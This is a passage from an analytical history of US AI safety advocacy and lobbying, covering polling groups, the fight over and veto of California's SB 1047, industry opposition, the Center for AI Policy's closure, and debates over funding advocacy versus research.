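- more money for NIST

None of these would have required a company to get a license before training a model. Each could also pass separately, which matters because Congress has never passed a comprehensive law on software or digital platforms, as Axios noted.

In *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (2024), founders Carson and Gastfriend listed three areas of work: first present harms such as algorithmic bias, then national security, and finally "emerging risks." Catastrophe would fall under the last, though they did not use the word. ARI is therefore a borderline AI safety group, because it works on catastrophic risk and shares donors with groups that work on little else, but its stated mission is much broader. Its liaison to Congress, Doug Calidas, had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to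 Senator Joe Manchin. U.S. Senate records date ARI's lobbying registration to March 11, 2024, five days after the launch.

### The AI Policy Institute and the AI Policy Network

Daniel Colson, who had started a cryptocurrency company, launched the AI Policy Institute in August 2023. The institute is a 501(c)(3) that conducts polls, and its first money came from donors in technology and finance whom Colson did not name. He had once helped run a project to start effective altruism groups at universities, but by the time Matsakis wrote about him he was trying to distance himself from the movement. It had lost much of its reputation when one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was arrested for fraud.

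YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute's first poll. According to the institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 72 percent wanted to slow AI development down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. Seventy percent agreed with a statement similar to the one CAIS had published in May. The institute said it would use such results to "pressure lawmakers to take action," and by October it had met with two dozen of them.

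These polls call for some caution because their sponsor wanted a particular answer. AI Impacts, a research group that collects surveys on AI, calls the institute "a pro-caution advocacy organization." But the institute's results were not unusual. In another of its polls, 49 percent supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25 percent opposed one. Two YouGov polls on a six-month pause, which AI Impacts lists separately, found 56 and 80 percent in favor. The gap between the two YouGov polls is a better reason for caution than the institute's motives, since it suggests that many people had no firm opinion and that the wording or the sample made a large difference. The institute also conceded that AI mattered less to voters than other issues, so a senator could agree with 72 percent of voters and still expect to lose no votes by doing nothing.

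Colson also leads a 501(c)(4), the AI Policy Network, which began lobbying in early 2024, at first through outside firms. It is much more direct about its fears than the CAIS Action Fund or ARI. Starr, the network's chief operating officer, wrote in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, a 2025 appeal for donations, that the network talks to members of Congress about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most things people can, and the danger of losing control of it. Starr also said the network's money came entirely from individual donors. The network wanted security rules for data centers and transparency rules for companies building frontier models.

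It lobbied mainly through private conversation. In about a year it held more than two dozen events with members of Congress, usually dinners, each lasting one to three hours and divided about equally between the parties. Mark Beall, who handles its government relations, had been the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In April 2025 the network also hired Skyline Capitol, the firm of Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Skyline Capitol's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) describes its subject less blandly than most, listing "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence."

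### Licensing, and how openly to talk about catastrophe

FLI turned from advocating a pause to advocating licensing. In October 2023, it and Encode Justice wrote to congressional leaders on AI. Encode Justice, now called Encode, was a youth movement of nearly 900 people that had worked on harms such as algorithmic bias. Their *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023) supported tiered federal licensing, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models, similar to a proposal by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was safe, fair and reliable before releasing it. The two organizations rejected what they called a "false choice" between addressing present harms and preventing future catastrophe, arguing that one licensing agency could test for both. Encode did not register its own lobbyist until March 2025.

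| Group | Main themes | Early requests | Start of federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Loss of control, present harms | Six-month pause, then licensing | Before 2023, through a firm |
| CAIS Action Fund | National security, US leadership | Chip factories, hardware security | September 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | Catastrophe | Permits, liability, power to halt projects | November 2023 |
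| AI Policy Network | Loss of control | Data center security, transparency | Early 2024 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Present harms, national security, emerging risks | Audit board, cloud customer checks, money for NIST | March 2024 |
| Encode | Present harms, catastrophe | Licensing | March 2025 |

The groups differed more in what they asked for than in whom they hired, and a group could evidently hire Washington insiders and still talk about superintelligence. Even the Center for AI Policy, whose co-founder Thomas Larsen came from technical safety research at MIRI, hired a firm with experienced congressional staff. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* shows that one of its lobbyists had been chief of staff to two Republican congressmen. Larsen later advised the AI Policy Network, working alongside Beall, the former Pentagon official.

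The groups that used the most frightening language also did not always make the largest demands. The AI Policy Network spoke of humanity losing control but asked for transparency, while Encode spent much of its letter on bias and disinformation and asked for licensing. Timing explains some of the difference, since the network made its requests in 2025 and Encode made its requests in the months when senators were openly discussing a licensing agency.

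A group that talks about national security can win support for secure data centers from legislators who don't believe that AI might escape human control. But those legislators may then also support faster AI development to beat China. A group that names its real concern avoids that misunderstanding but risks being dismissed. Starr wrote that members of both parties had received the network's frank approach well, but he was asking for donations at the time, and legislators who are friendly over dinner may not vote the way the network wants.

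### Politico's report on the first lobbyists

In February 2024 Brendan Bordelon of Politico, who had investigated the Horizon fellows the previous fall, reported on the new registrations in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*. He described them as an escalation by a movement that had relied on think tanks and fellowships. The Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. Their money came from organizations with close ties to the AI industry, such as Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which Tallinn backs.

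Critics told Bordelon that the campaign was a smokescreen that would help large AI companies avoid regulation and competition. They said that talk of extinction drew attention away from problems such as discrimination and lost jobs, and that the resulting rules would keep smaller firms out of the market. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile review of the year, made a similar charge, calling the whole movement an influence campaign backed by technology billionaires.

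The accusation combines two claims that do not fit together well. If the large companies wanted to avoid regulation, the Center for AI Policy was a poor ally. It wanted to make developers liable for "severe harms," require permits for high-risk systems, and let a regulator halt projects in an emergency. The claim about competition, which Deborah Raji had already made in Bordelon's earlier article, is more plausible. Altman himself had discussed licensing with senators, which suggests OpenAI did not expect licenses to ruin it.

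Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, told Bordelon that the risks were still neglected and that AI was developing faster than efforts to deal with them. That was a reason to lobby, but it did not answer the charge about competition. Hendrycks had answered the charge of distraction the previous May, when he wrote that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. This is true of societies in general, but Congress has limited attention and passes few technology laws, so the critics had a point about priorities. The Center for AI Policy eventually turned the accusation around, arguing in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* that the large technology companies were themselves lobbying against every mandatory safeguard.

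Bordelon's figures also show that the new lobbying was small. The two new groups together spent about $200,000 on lobbying from October to December 2023. That year, Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that played a key role in drafting President Biden's October executive order on AI.

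## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the industry lobby

The safety groups' first large legislative fight was in California. Congress had discussed frontier AI throughout 2023 but passed no rules for it. On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophe.

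In California, outside organizations can sponsor a bill, which usually means that they help to write it and lobby for it alongside the legislator who introduced it. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill had three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a group that works mainly on economic policy. (Some news reports credited the Center for AI Safety itself, but the formal sponsor was its lobbying arm.)

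### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times the amount used to train any model that existed in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further) would have been responsible for the result if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could have changed only for inflation.

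The bill addressed "critical harms," which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

A developer of a covered model would have had to:

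- protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down every copy it controlled
- write a safety and security protocol before training began, and publish it with trade secrets and other sensitive details removed
- test the model before release, and hold it back if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours

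The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These sums are small beside the losses from a $500 million cyberattack, so the main deterrent would have been the damages a court could also award.

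SB 1047 required less than the safety groups had asked of Congress in 2023. The Future of Life Institute and Encode had wanted developers to get a federal license. Under the bill, a developer would have decided for itself whether a model was safe enough to release and been held responsible for the decision afterward.

### The amendments and Anthropic's change of position

The bill was stricter when the Senate first considered it. In the April version, a developer had to determine before training whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities in a model, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that could rule them out was exempt from most other duties. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued safety standards and reviewed developers' reports. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

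The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers had to decide whether a model was exempt before training it, but could not know what it was capable of until afterward. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that the rule was confusing. In June it removed the exemption, so that the full set of duties would apply to every covered model, and made outside audits compulsory.

In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators accepted all its amendments. It agreed that companies should publish safety plans and tell the truth about them. It objected to letting the state judge those plans before anything had gone wrong, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and its staff had found many ambiguities in it the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic proposed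 that courts instead hold a developer partly liable if a weakness in its plan contributed to a catastrophe.

That approach avoids writing mistaken safety methods into law. But liability deters less when a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth, because courts can't collect more than the company has.

On August 15 the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments from Wiener that met many of Anthropic's requests. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that developers would now have to take "reasonable care," a standard courts already use in injury cases. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the final text.

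| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, though some of its powers went to another agency |
| Restrict enforcement before any harm occurs | Mostly accepted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's safety protocol | Accepted |
| Drop a rule requiring uniform prices for AI models and computing power | Accepted |
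| Drop identity checks on cloud computing customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Rejected; the limit stayed at 72 hours |
| Protect only developers' own employees as whistleblowers | Rejected; contractors stayed in |

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the benefits of the bill's new version "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It called the new version about halfway between the original bill and the one it had suggested. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign, but it undercut the claim that no leading developer could accept the bill. Anthropic said a company like itself could feasibly comply. It also thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

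### The arguments against the bill

OpenAI took the opposite view of Congress on the same day. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological weapons and similar dangers are matters of national security, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. A patchwork of state laws, it argued, would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It did not ask Wiener to remove any particular duty from the bill. It said it supported three bills in Congress that would have given a federal AI safety institute a basis in law, provided computing resources for researchers, and paid for AI education, though none of these measures would have required OpenAI to test a model.

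OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune (2024). Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern. Meta warned that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work.

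The threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded because, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* noted, the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. To avoid it, a developer would have had to stop offering its models to Californians, not just move its headquarters to Texas.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the bill would shut down small businesses and let China take the lead in AI. Few small businesses spend $100 million training a model, so almost none would have had to comply. But many of them build products on open models, which developers such as Meta publish for anyone to download and modify. If the law deterred Meta from publishing its next model, those businesses would lose the chance to build on it.

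Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) that he feared a developer could run all the proper tests and still be liable when somebody else modified the model and caused harm. Wiener had addressed part of this objection by limiting the shutdown rule to copies that the developer controlled. But the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless the other company's fine-tuning passed the bill's threshold, about 30 percent of the computing power needed for the smallest covered model. The Assembly committee's staff noted that a model's behavior can start to change after 50 to 100 training examples, and doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. The August amendments required reasonable care rather than anything like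 a guarantee, but no court had decided what reasonable care means for a model that other people can retrain.

The most damaging opposition may have come from Democrats in Congress. On August 15, eight House Democrats from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also came out against it. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated their objections in a letter to the Assembly speaker after the amendments. They wrote that the tests and standards the bill relied on were still badly underdeveloped. They argued that restricting open models would achieve little, because someone could publish the same model in another state and Californians could download it. They preferred federal controls on physical materials and tools to prevent biological and chemical attacks. They also thought the bill dealt with speculative dangers when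 people were already using AI for scams and nonconsensual pornography.

Lofgren and Eshoo did praise the bill's public reporting, whistleblower protections and planned public computing cluster. Writing for Encode in *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi expressed surprise that members of a gridlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state that was acting. OpenAI quoted Lofgren in its own letter. The congressional Democrats' opposition probably made it easier for a Democratic governor to reject a bill that a Democratic legislature had passed.

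### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Only one senator had voted against the bill in May, so opposition had grown even though Wiener had since given up some of its toughest provisions. The Assembly vote was six short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

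Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost (Newsom 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security." He also objected that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky.

The first of these complaints suggests a broader law and the second a narrower one. Wiener responded that the governor was criticizing the bill for going both too far and not far enough. The complaints are consistent, however, if one thinks the state should regulate uses of AI rather than models, as IBM's Christina Montgomery had proposed to the Senate in 2023. Newsom was also right that the bill would not have covered cheap but dangerous models, though his veto left expensive ones uncovered too. The state agency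 could have lowered the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million minimum, so the legislature would have had to amend the law to cover cheaper models.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and might well need its own rules if Congress did nothing. He also signed narrower AI bills that year, on subjects such as deepfakes and labeling. Tony Samp, who had lobbied for the Future of Life Institute, told Roll Call there were 17. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its objections while there was still time to change the bill.

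### The industry campaign in Congress

The industry had already changed the debate in Washington by the time California voted. In May 2024 Brendan Bordelon of Politico, who had earlier reported on the Horizon fellows and the first safety lobbyists, described a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta. It also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, several AI startups and the network of the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They told legislators that AI was much more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

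IBM and Meta had a particular reason to resist licensing because both favored open models. A company that releases a model openly can promise a regulator little about how people will use it.

Bordelon found that several influential legislators had become less worried about AI. In 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said he was "freaked out" by frontier models and called for regulation. By May 2024 he was helping to lead the House task force on AI and was not convinced that Congress needed to crack down on these models. He told Bordelon that being scared was not enough to write a law: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm." The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, called licensing "the wrong path" and said that more of his colleagues now shared his doubts.

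Bordelon credited the campaign with this change, and Obernolte had spent months talking with IBM and its allies. That shows only access and timing, which is about as much as Bordelon's earlier articles had shown for the safety groups' influence. Lieu's question was also fair, and he could have thought of it without any lobbyist. The safety groups were asking Congress to act against harms that had not yet happened, and many of their public statements did not explain step by step how a model would cause them. The disclosure reports also don't show how much IBM or Meta spent on this argument.

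The change in Congress weakened one of the main arguments against SB 1047. OpenAI and Lofgren wanted California to leave frontier models to the federal government, but by then both leaders of the House task force had expressed doubts about strict federal rules. After the veto, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Pelosi and other California Democrats who had sought it to pass federal versions of the provisions they had praised, MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*. Congress passed no binding safety rules for frontier models that year.

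### Competing explanations of the defeat

Anthropic thought the bill had been too demanding. In its August letter, it blamed much of the opposition on the sponsors, saying they had underestimated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process." The early drafts support this view. They included a rule on uniform prices for computing power, which had little to do with catastrophe and gave cloud companies a reason to fight the bill. The amendments also won, or nearly won, Anthropic's support.

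But they won over few others. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told Assembly members in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, acknowledged in a joint letter with other groups that the amendments were made in good faith, but still objected to any regulation of how companies develop models, as opposed to how people misuse them. OpenAI objected to states regulating frontier models at all. A narrower bill would not have satisfied any of these opponents, although it might have satisfied Newsom.

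Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the veto on the power of a "deep pocketed" industry. The opponents did have more lobbyists and more established trade associations, but the sponsors seem to have had allies too. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they and Wiener listed several large unions, the National Organization for Women, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies and more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood. Over 4,000 people had called the governor's office that month to ask him to sign. This coalition got the bill through both houses by wide margins, but it lacked influence over Newsom and the state's Democrats in Washington. Nobody has shown that money decided the position of either.

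Wiener was more hopeful on the day of the veto, arguing that the fight had greatly advanced the cause of AI safety. Later events partly supported his view. *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, recounts that Newsom convened a group of experts whose recommendations became the basis of SB 53, the narrower transparency law that California adopted in 2025. Wiener also wrote that bill, and according to Encode AI (2025), two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, sponsored it too.

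The new bill kept SB 1047's published safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections, which had drawn less criticism in principle than the rest of that bill. The fight over SB 1047 therefore probably shaped the new bill by showing Wiener which provisions he could keep. But California may not have needed that fight. In July 2024, Anthropic had proposed a law built around published safety plans, and if Wiener had started from something similar, he might have had a law a year earlier.

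## The Center for AI Policy, 2023–2025, and the dispute over funding advocacy

The Center for AI Policy asked Congress for a stricter law than any version of SB 1047, the California bill that Scott Wiener was softening at the time to win votes. The center closed in 2025, after most of the large AI safety funders turned it down. It is the best-documented early attempt to lobby openly on catastrophic risk, because its staff wrote at length about their work and mistakes when the money ran out. They also accused the funders of paying for too much research and too little advocacy.

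Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, wrote in a May 2025 appeal for donations that four volunteers with no political experience had started it in June 2023. It hired its first professionals that winter, and most of the volunteers left soon afterward. Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer, joined to write legislation and ended up also managing the staff and raising the money. The center had ten employees by January 2025, but averaged about six over its life.

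### The model bill

The center's main proposal was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, which congressional offices could use as a draft for their own bills. Several senators had published one- or two-page frameworks for regulating frontier AI. Mitt Romney and three colleagues turned theirs into a bill in December 2024, but it dealt only with weapons of mass destruction.

The center published its first version in April 2024. A year later it published a second, which it tried to make more appealing to Republicans by giving more of the work to private auditors and less to a government agency. Developers of frontier models would have needed outside audits. A small federal office would have checked each audit and could have blocked the model's release if it was not satisfied, so the developer would in effect have needed a license.

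Some companies hired outside evaluators voluntarily, but because no law required an audit, they could give the evaluators little time or let them test only a prototype. Green-Lowe expected that a legal requirement would give auditors more bargaining power. Auditors who depended on AI companies for work might still have been lenient, so much would have depended on whether the federal office could recognize a bad audit. The bill would have let the office hire technical experts quickly and pay them more than the government usually does.

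The bill also dealt with who would pay for a catastrophe. If a developer and a small plug-in maker were both at fault, victims could have collected all their damages from the developer, even if the plug-in maker had no money. The federal government could have sued on the public's behalf. Private victims could have sued under the bill only if their combined losses were at least $1 billion. Below that, they would have had to rely on existing law.

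Large data centers would have had to meet minimum security standards and check their customers' identities. Wholesalers would have had to report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter. Green-Lowe wanted the government to be able to order a pause in AI development, though he did not ask for one. Without these records, he argued, the government would need months to find the data centers and hire people who could tell which models to stop.

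Finally, emergency powers would have let officials act immediately if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Green-Lowe had in mind crises that unfold over days or weeks, which is too fast for Congress to pass a law but slow enough for a government to respond. He also thought that officials without agreed powers might overreact, for instance by nationalizing all advanced AI over a marginal threat.

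Green-Lowe thought this was the strongest bill that Congress would listen to. When the center's staff brought up a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they got "blank stares" and the meeting soon ended, but offices invited them back when they talked about mandatory audits. He did not expect the bill to pass soon, but he wanted congressional staff to know it well enough to use it after a disaster, much as Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

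In the meantime the center promoted smaller measures. Its 2025 plan focused on protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, improving cybersecurity and planning for frontier models, with a draft bill for each. It also submitted fifteen proposals, at the invitation of several offices, for the defense and spending bills that Congress has to pass every year.

### What 406 meetings achieved

By May 2025 the center had held 406 meetings with congressional offices, most of them in its second year. It also held eight briefings on subjects that already interested Congress, such as AI in education and the workforce, and more than 150 staffers attended. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, spent half an hour with them.

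Green-Lowe wrote that the center met about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate. Its reach was probably narrower, since it held 406 meetings over two years, or about 50 a quarter, and Congress has 535 members. Either few offices had anyone responsible for AI, or many offices met the center once or not at all.

All these figures measure activity, not influence. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), by Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at the center, concedes that "we don't really know" what the work achieved.

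Three offices changed draft bills at the center's suggestion, which is the best evidence that it influenced legislation. The changes included more power for a safety office and financial independence for safety officials. None of the bills passed. The center kept the offices' names secret, as Washington custom requires, so outsiders cannot judge how much the edits mattered.

The center also endorsed about a dozen bills. Three sponsors quoted it in their press releases, and the House science committee linked to several of its endorsements. It was the only organization listed as a supporter of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check their buyers. Green-Lowe thought this showed that advocates were badly neglecting useful bills. Williams cited research finding that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors,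 but organizations may also prefer to endorse bills that already look promising.

Other successes the center claimed have more than one possible cause. It endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, who later asked AI executives about their voluntary security commitments in language similar to that in the center's candidate survey. The center also took credit for friendlier press coverage of AI safety groups, which journalists had earlier portrayed as a billionaires' project. A reviewer of Williams's draft instead thought that journalists had turned their attention to the industry once they saw that it had more influence than the safety groups.

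The most basic and most believable result is that many staffers first heard from the center that AI might cause a catastrophe. In December 2024, Green-Lowe met with staff from at least five offices who were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers.

It is unclear how long such lessons last. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Segerie concludes that policymakers need to hear the same message many times, from different people. Congressional staff may respond differently from voters, but the study is a reason not to expect much from a single half-hour meeting.

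### Why the center closed

In May 2025 the center had about $150,000 in cash and needed about $133,000 a month, or $1.6 million a year. Green-Lowe saw no good way to cut costs. Nearly all the money went to staff whose pay was already below market rates, and only two of them were lobbyists.

A year earlier, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee and about one hour raising that person's salary for a year, so he hired as fast as he could find suitable people. In 2025, the center's funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund, all important funders of AI safety work, either turned the center down or did not reply.

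The funders gave Green-Lowe few reasons. In replies to readers, he recalled that donors eventually told him other groups were more cost-effective but would not say at what. If a funder had told him that the center had offended people or that its proposals were unrealistic, he would probably have accepted that the money was better spent elsewhere.

People familiar with the funders were more specific, telling Williams that the center had hired too quickly, which put people in jobs that did not suit them and left it short of technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two founding team members left early. One person who left told Williams that major legislation had come to look less achievable, and that they were "not excited about our team." Thomas Larsen, a co-founder, left in the spring of 2024, and Green-Lowe believed that funders had given his departure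 far too much weight.

These conversations persuaded Williams that the center's own mistakes mattered more than he had thought. Several other advocacy groups had started in the same period without any obvious trouble raising money. He was less sure that the fast hiring was a mistake at the time, since it was hard to predict that eager donors would lose interest within a year.

A reader who worked in government relations proposed another cause, that articles such as Politico's had made federal policy work riskier for prominent donors by tying advocacy groups to their funders. The reader did not know whether this had affected the center's funders, and no funder has confirmed that it did.

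The closure is weak evidence about whether open lobbying works. Congressional offices kept meeting with the center, but donors withdrew, partly because of faults that a better-run group might have avoided.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe argued that the center's troubles were part of a wider imbalance. He used organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to identify people working on AI governance in the United States, and sorted them by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organizations did.

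The result was the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe left out technical AI researchers, government employees and groups based in Britain. He also left out his own ten employees, because he expected them to lose their jobs, and the 22 at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The table shows how much some of these choices affect the result. The first and third rows are Green-Lowe's, and the other two are calculated from his figures.

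| Way of counting | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Adding the center's ten staff, all as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Allowing for researchers who do some advocacy | About 180 | About 65 | 2.8 |
| Adding Epoch AI's staff, all as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |

The ratio stays near three or four to one, but every row depends on job titles, so a think tank fellow who briefs officials every week counts as a researcher. Williams acknowledged that the line is blurry, especially at organizations such as RAND and CSET, whose researchers work with policymakers. He still thought five to one was more realistic, and guessed that including technical safety researchers would make the ratio about 13 to one. Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names but offered to show it to people he trusted, so few outsiders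 can check how he sorted the names.

A ratio also cannot show that there are too many researchers unless one knows what the right number is. Green-Lowe compared advocates to people building houses and researchers to surveyors. One surveyor who helps a thousand builders use the land well is worth having, but if there are only two builders, neither should spend the year surveying. In his view, research helps only by making advocates' work more effective. With fewer than 60 advocates in the country, he thought most new research papers would have almost no effect on what AI companies do.

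The analogy holds only if people already know which policies to pursue, and Open Philanthropy's staff had long doubted that they did. If a policy might be a mistake, a little research can be more useful than a lot of advocacy. Green-Lowe answered that researchers had already produced plenty of sound proposals that nobody had drafted as bills or taken to Congress.

Segerie repeated the 3.6 figure in July 2026 without making a new count. He wanted at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three. He admitted a conflict of interest, since his own think tank does this sort of advocacy. But others in the field may have been coming to agree with him. In a February 2026 survey he cites, AI safety leaders put advocacy, policy and governance among their top priorities.

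### How much money goes to advocacy

Williams estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy, by which he meant the kind of lobbying 501(c)(4) groups do. He found that it received less than 2 percent of the funding in publicly disclosed grants. The true share was almost certainly higher, because many grants are private and some funders avoid publicizing political ones. He was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone who knew the field well put it between 1 and 10 percent, with a best guess of 2.5 percent.

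Total spending on AI safety was just as uncertain. Williams put it at $400 million to $2 billion a year, with a best guess of $800 million. At 2.5 percent of that best guess, advocacy would receive $20 million. But the low ends of his ranges give $4 million for advocacy (1 percent of $400 million), and the high ends give $300 million (15 percent of $2 billion). Funders would have reason to worry about neglecting advocacy if it received $4 million, but much less reason if it received $300 million.

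The estimate also depends on how advocacy is defined. Williams's contact thought that advocacy in a broader sense received perhaps 5 to 15 percent of funding. The definition mattered again in 2026, when *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* urged donors to support 501(c)(4) groups, arguing that AI safety charities were much less short of money. A reader pointed out several large policy grants that the post had missed, and the author replied that all the recipients seemed to be charities. But charities also do advocacy, and counting only 501(c)(4) groups leaves it out.

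### What each funder would support

Williams also looked through the main funders' public grants in 2025. The table combines his findings with Green-Lowe's account of who turned the center down.

| Funder | Support for 501(c)(4) groups | Response to the Center for AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Americans for Responsible Innovation; no others listed | Declined |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several, including Encode and the CAIS Action Fund | Funded it |
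| Future of Life Institute | Its own lobbying arm and, more recently, Encode | Application pending in May 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | None listed, but it does not list most of its grants | Declined |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None found | Declined |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | None found | Not known |
| Founders Pledge | Excludes them | Not known |

Few of these funders rejected advocacy altogether. Williams concluded that most set very high standards, expecting outstanding leaders and a staff with long experience in AI safety or on Capitol Hill. By 2025 each member of the center's government relations staff had at least a decade of such experience, but Green-Lowe had never formally led an organization before. Newcomers also have trouble meeting such standards, because they need funding to gain the advocacy experience that funders expect.

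Open Philanthropy said that a rejection did not mean it thought the work was bad, and it referred some groups to other donors. The foundation of its main backers, Moskovitz and Tuna, did not want to fund certain kinds of right-of-center advocacy, though it later agreed to consider such grants case by case. Open Philanthropy did pay for work close to lobbying. It lists a $3 million grant over two years to the Center for Responsible Innovation, the charity linked to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

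Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the most willing of the large funders, announced in 2025 that it would place limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups. The law explains some of this reluctance. Williams estimated that about 38 percent of American giving comes through channels that often cannot support such groups: foundations, company matching programs and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction). He had not confirmed how strict these restrictions were.

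Green-Lowe also suspected bias. He looked up the careers of grantmakers at five AI safety funders and counted the equivalent of 19 researchers and five people with political experience, nearly the same ratio as in the field. He thought researchers naturally preferred to fund other researchers. The similar ratios could equally mean that funders who had decided to support research hired people who understood it. Funders also consulted outside political experts, and Open Philanthropy and Longview began hiring their own in 2025.

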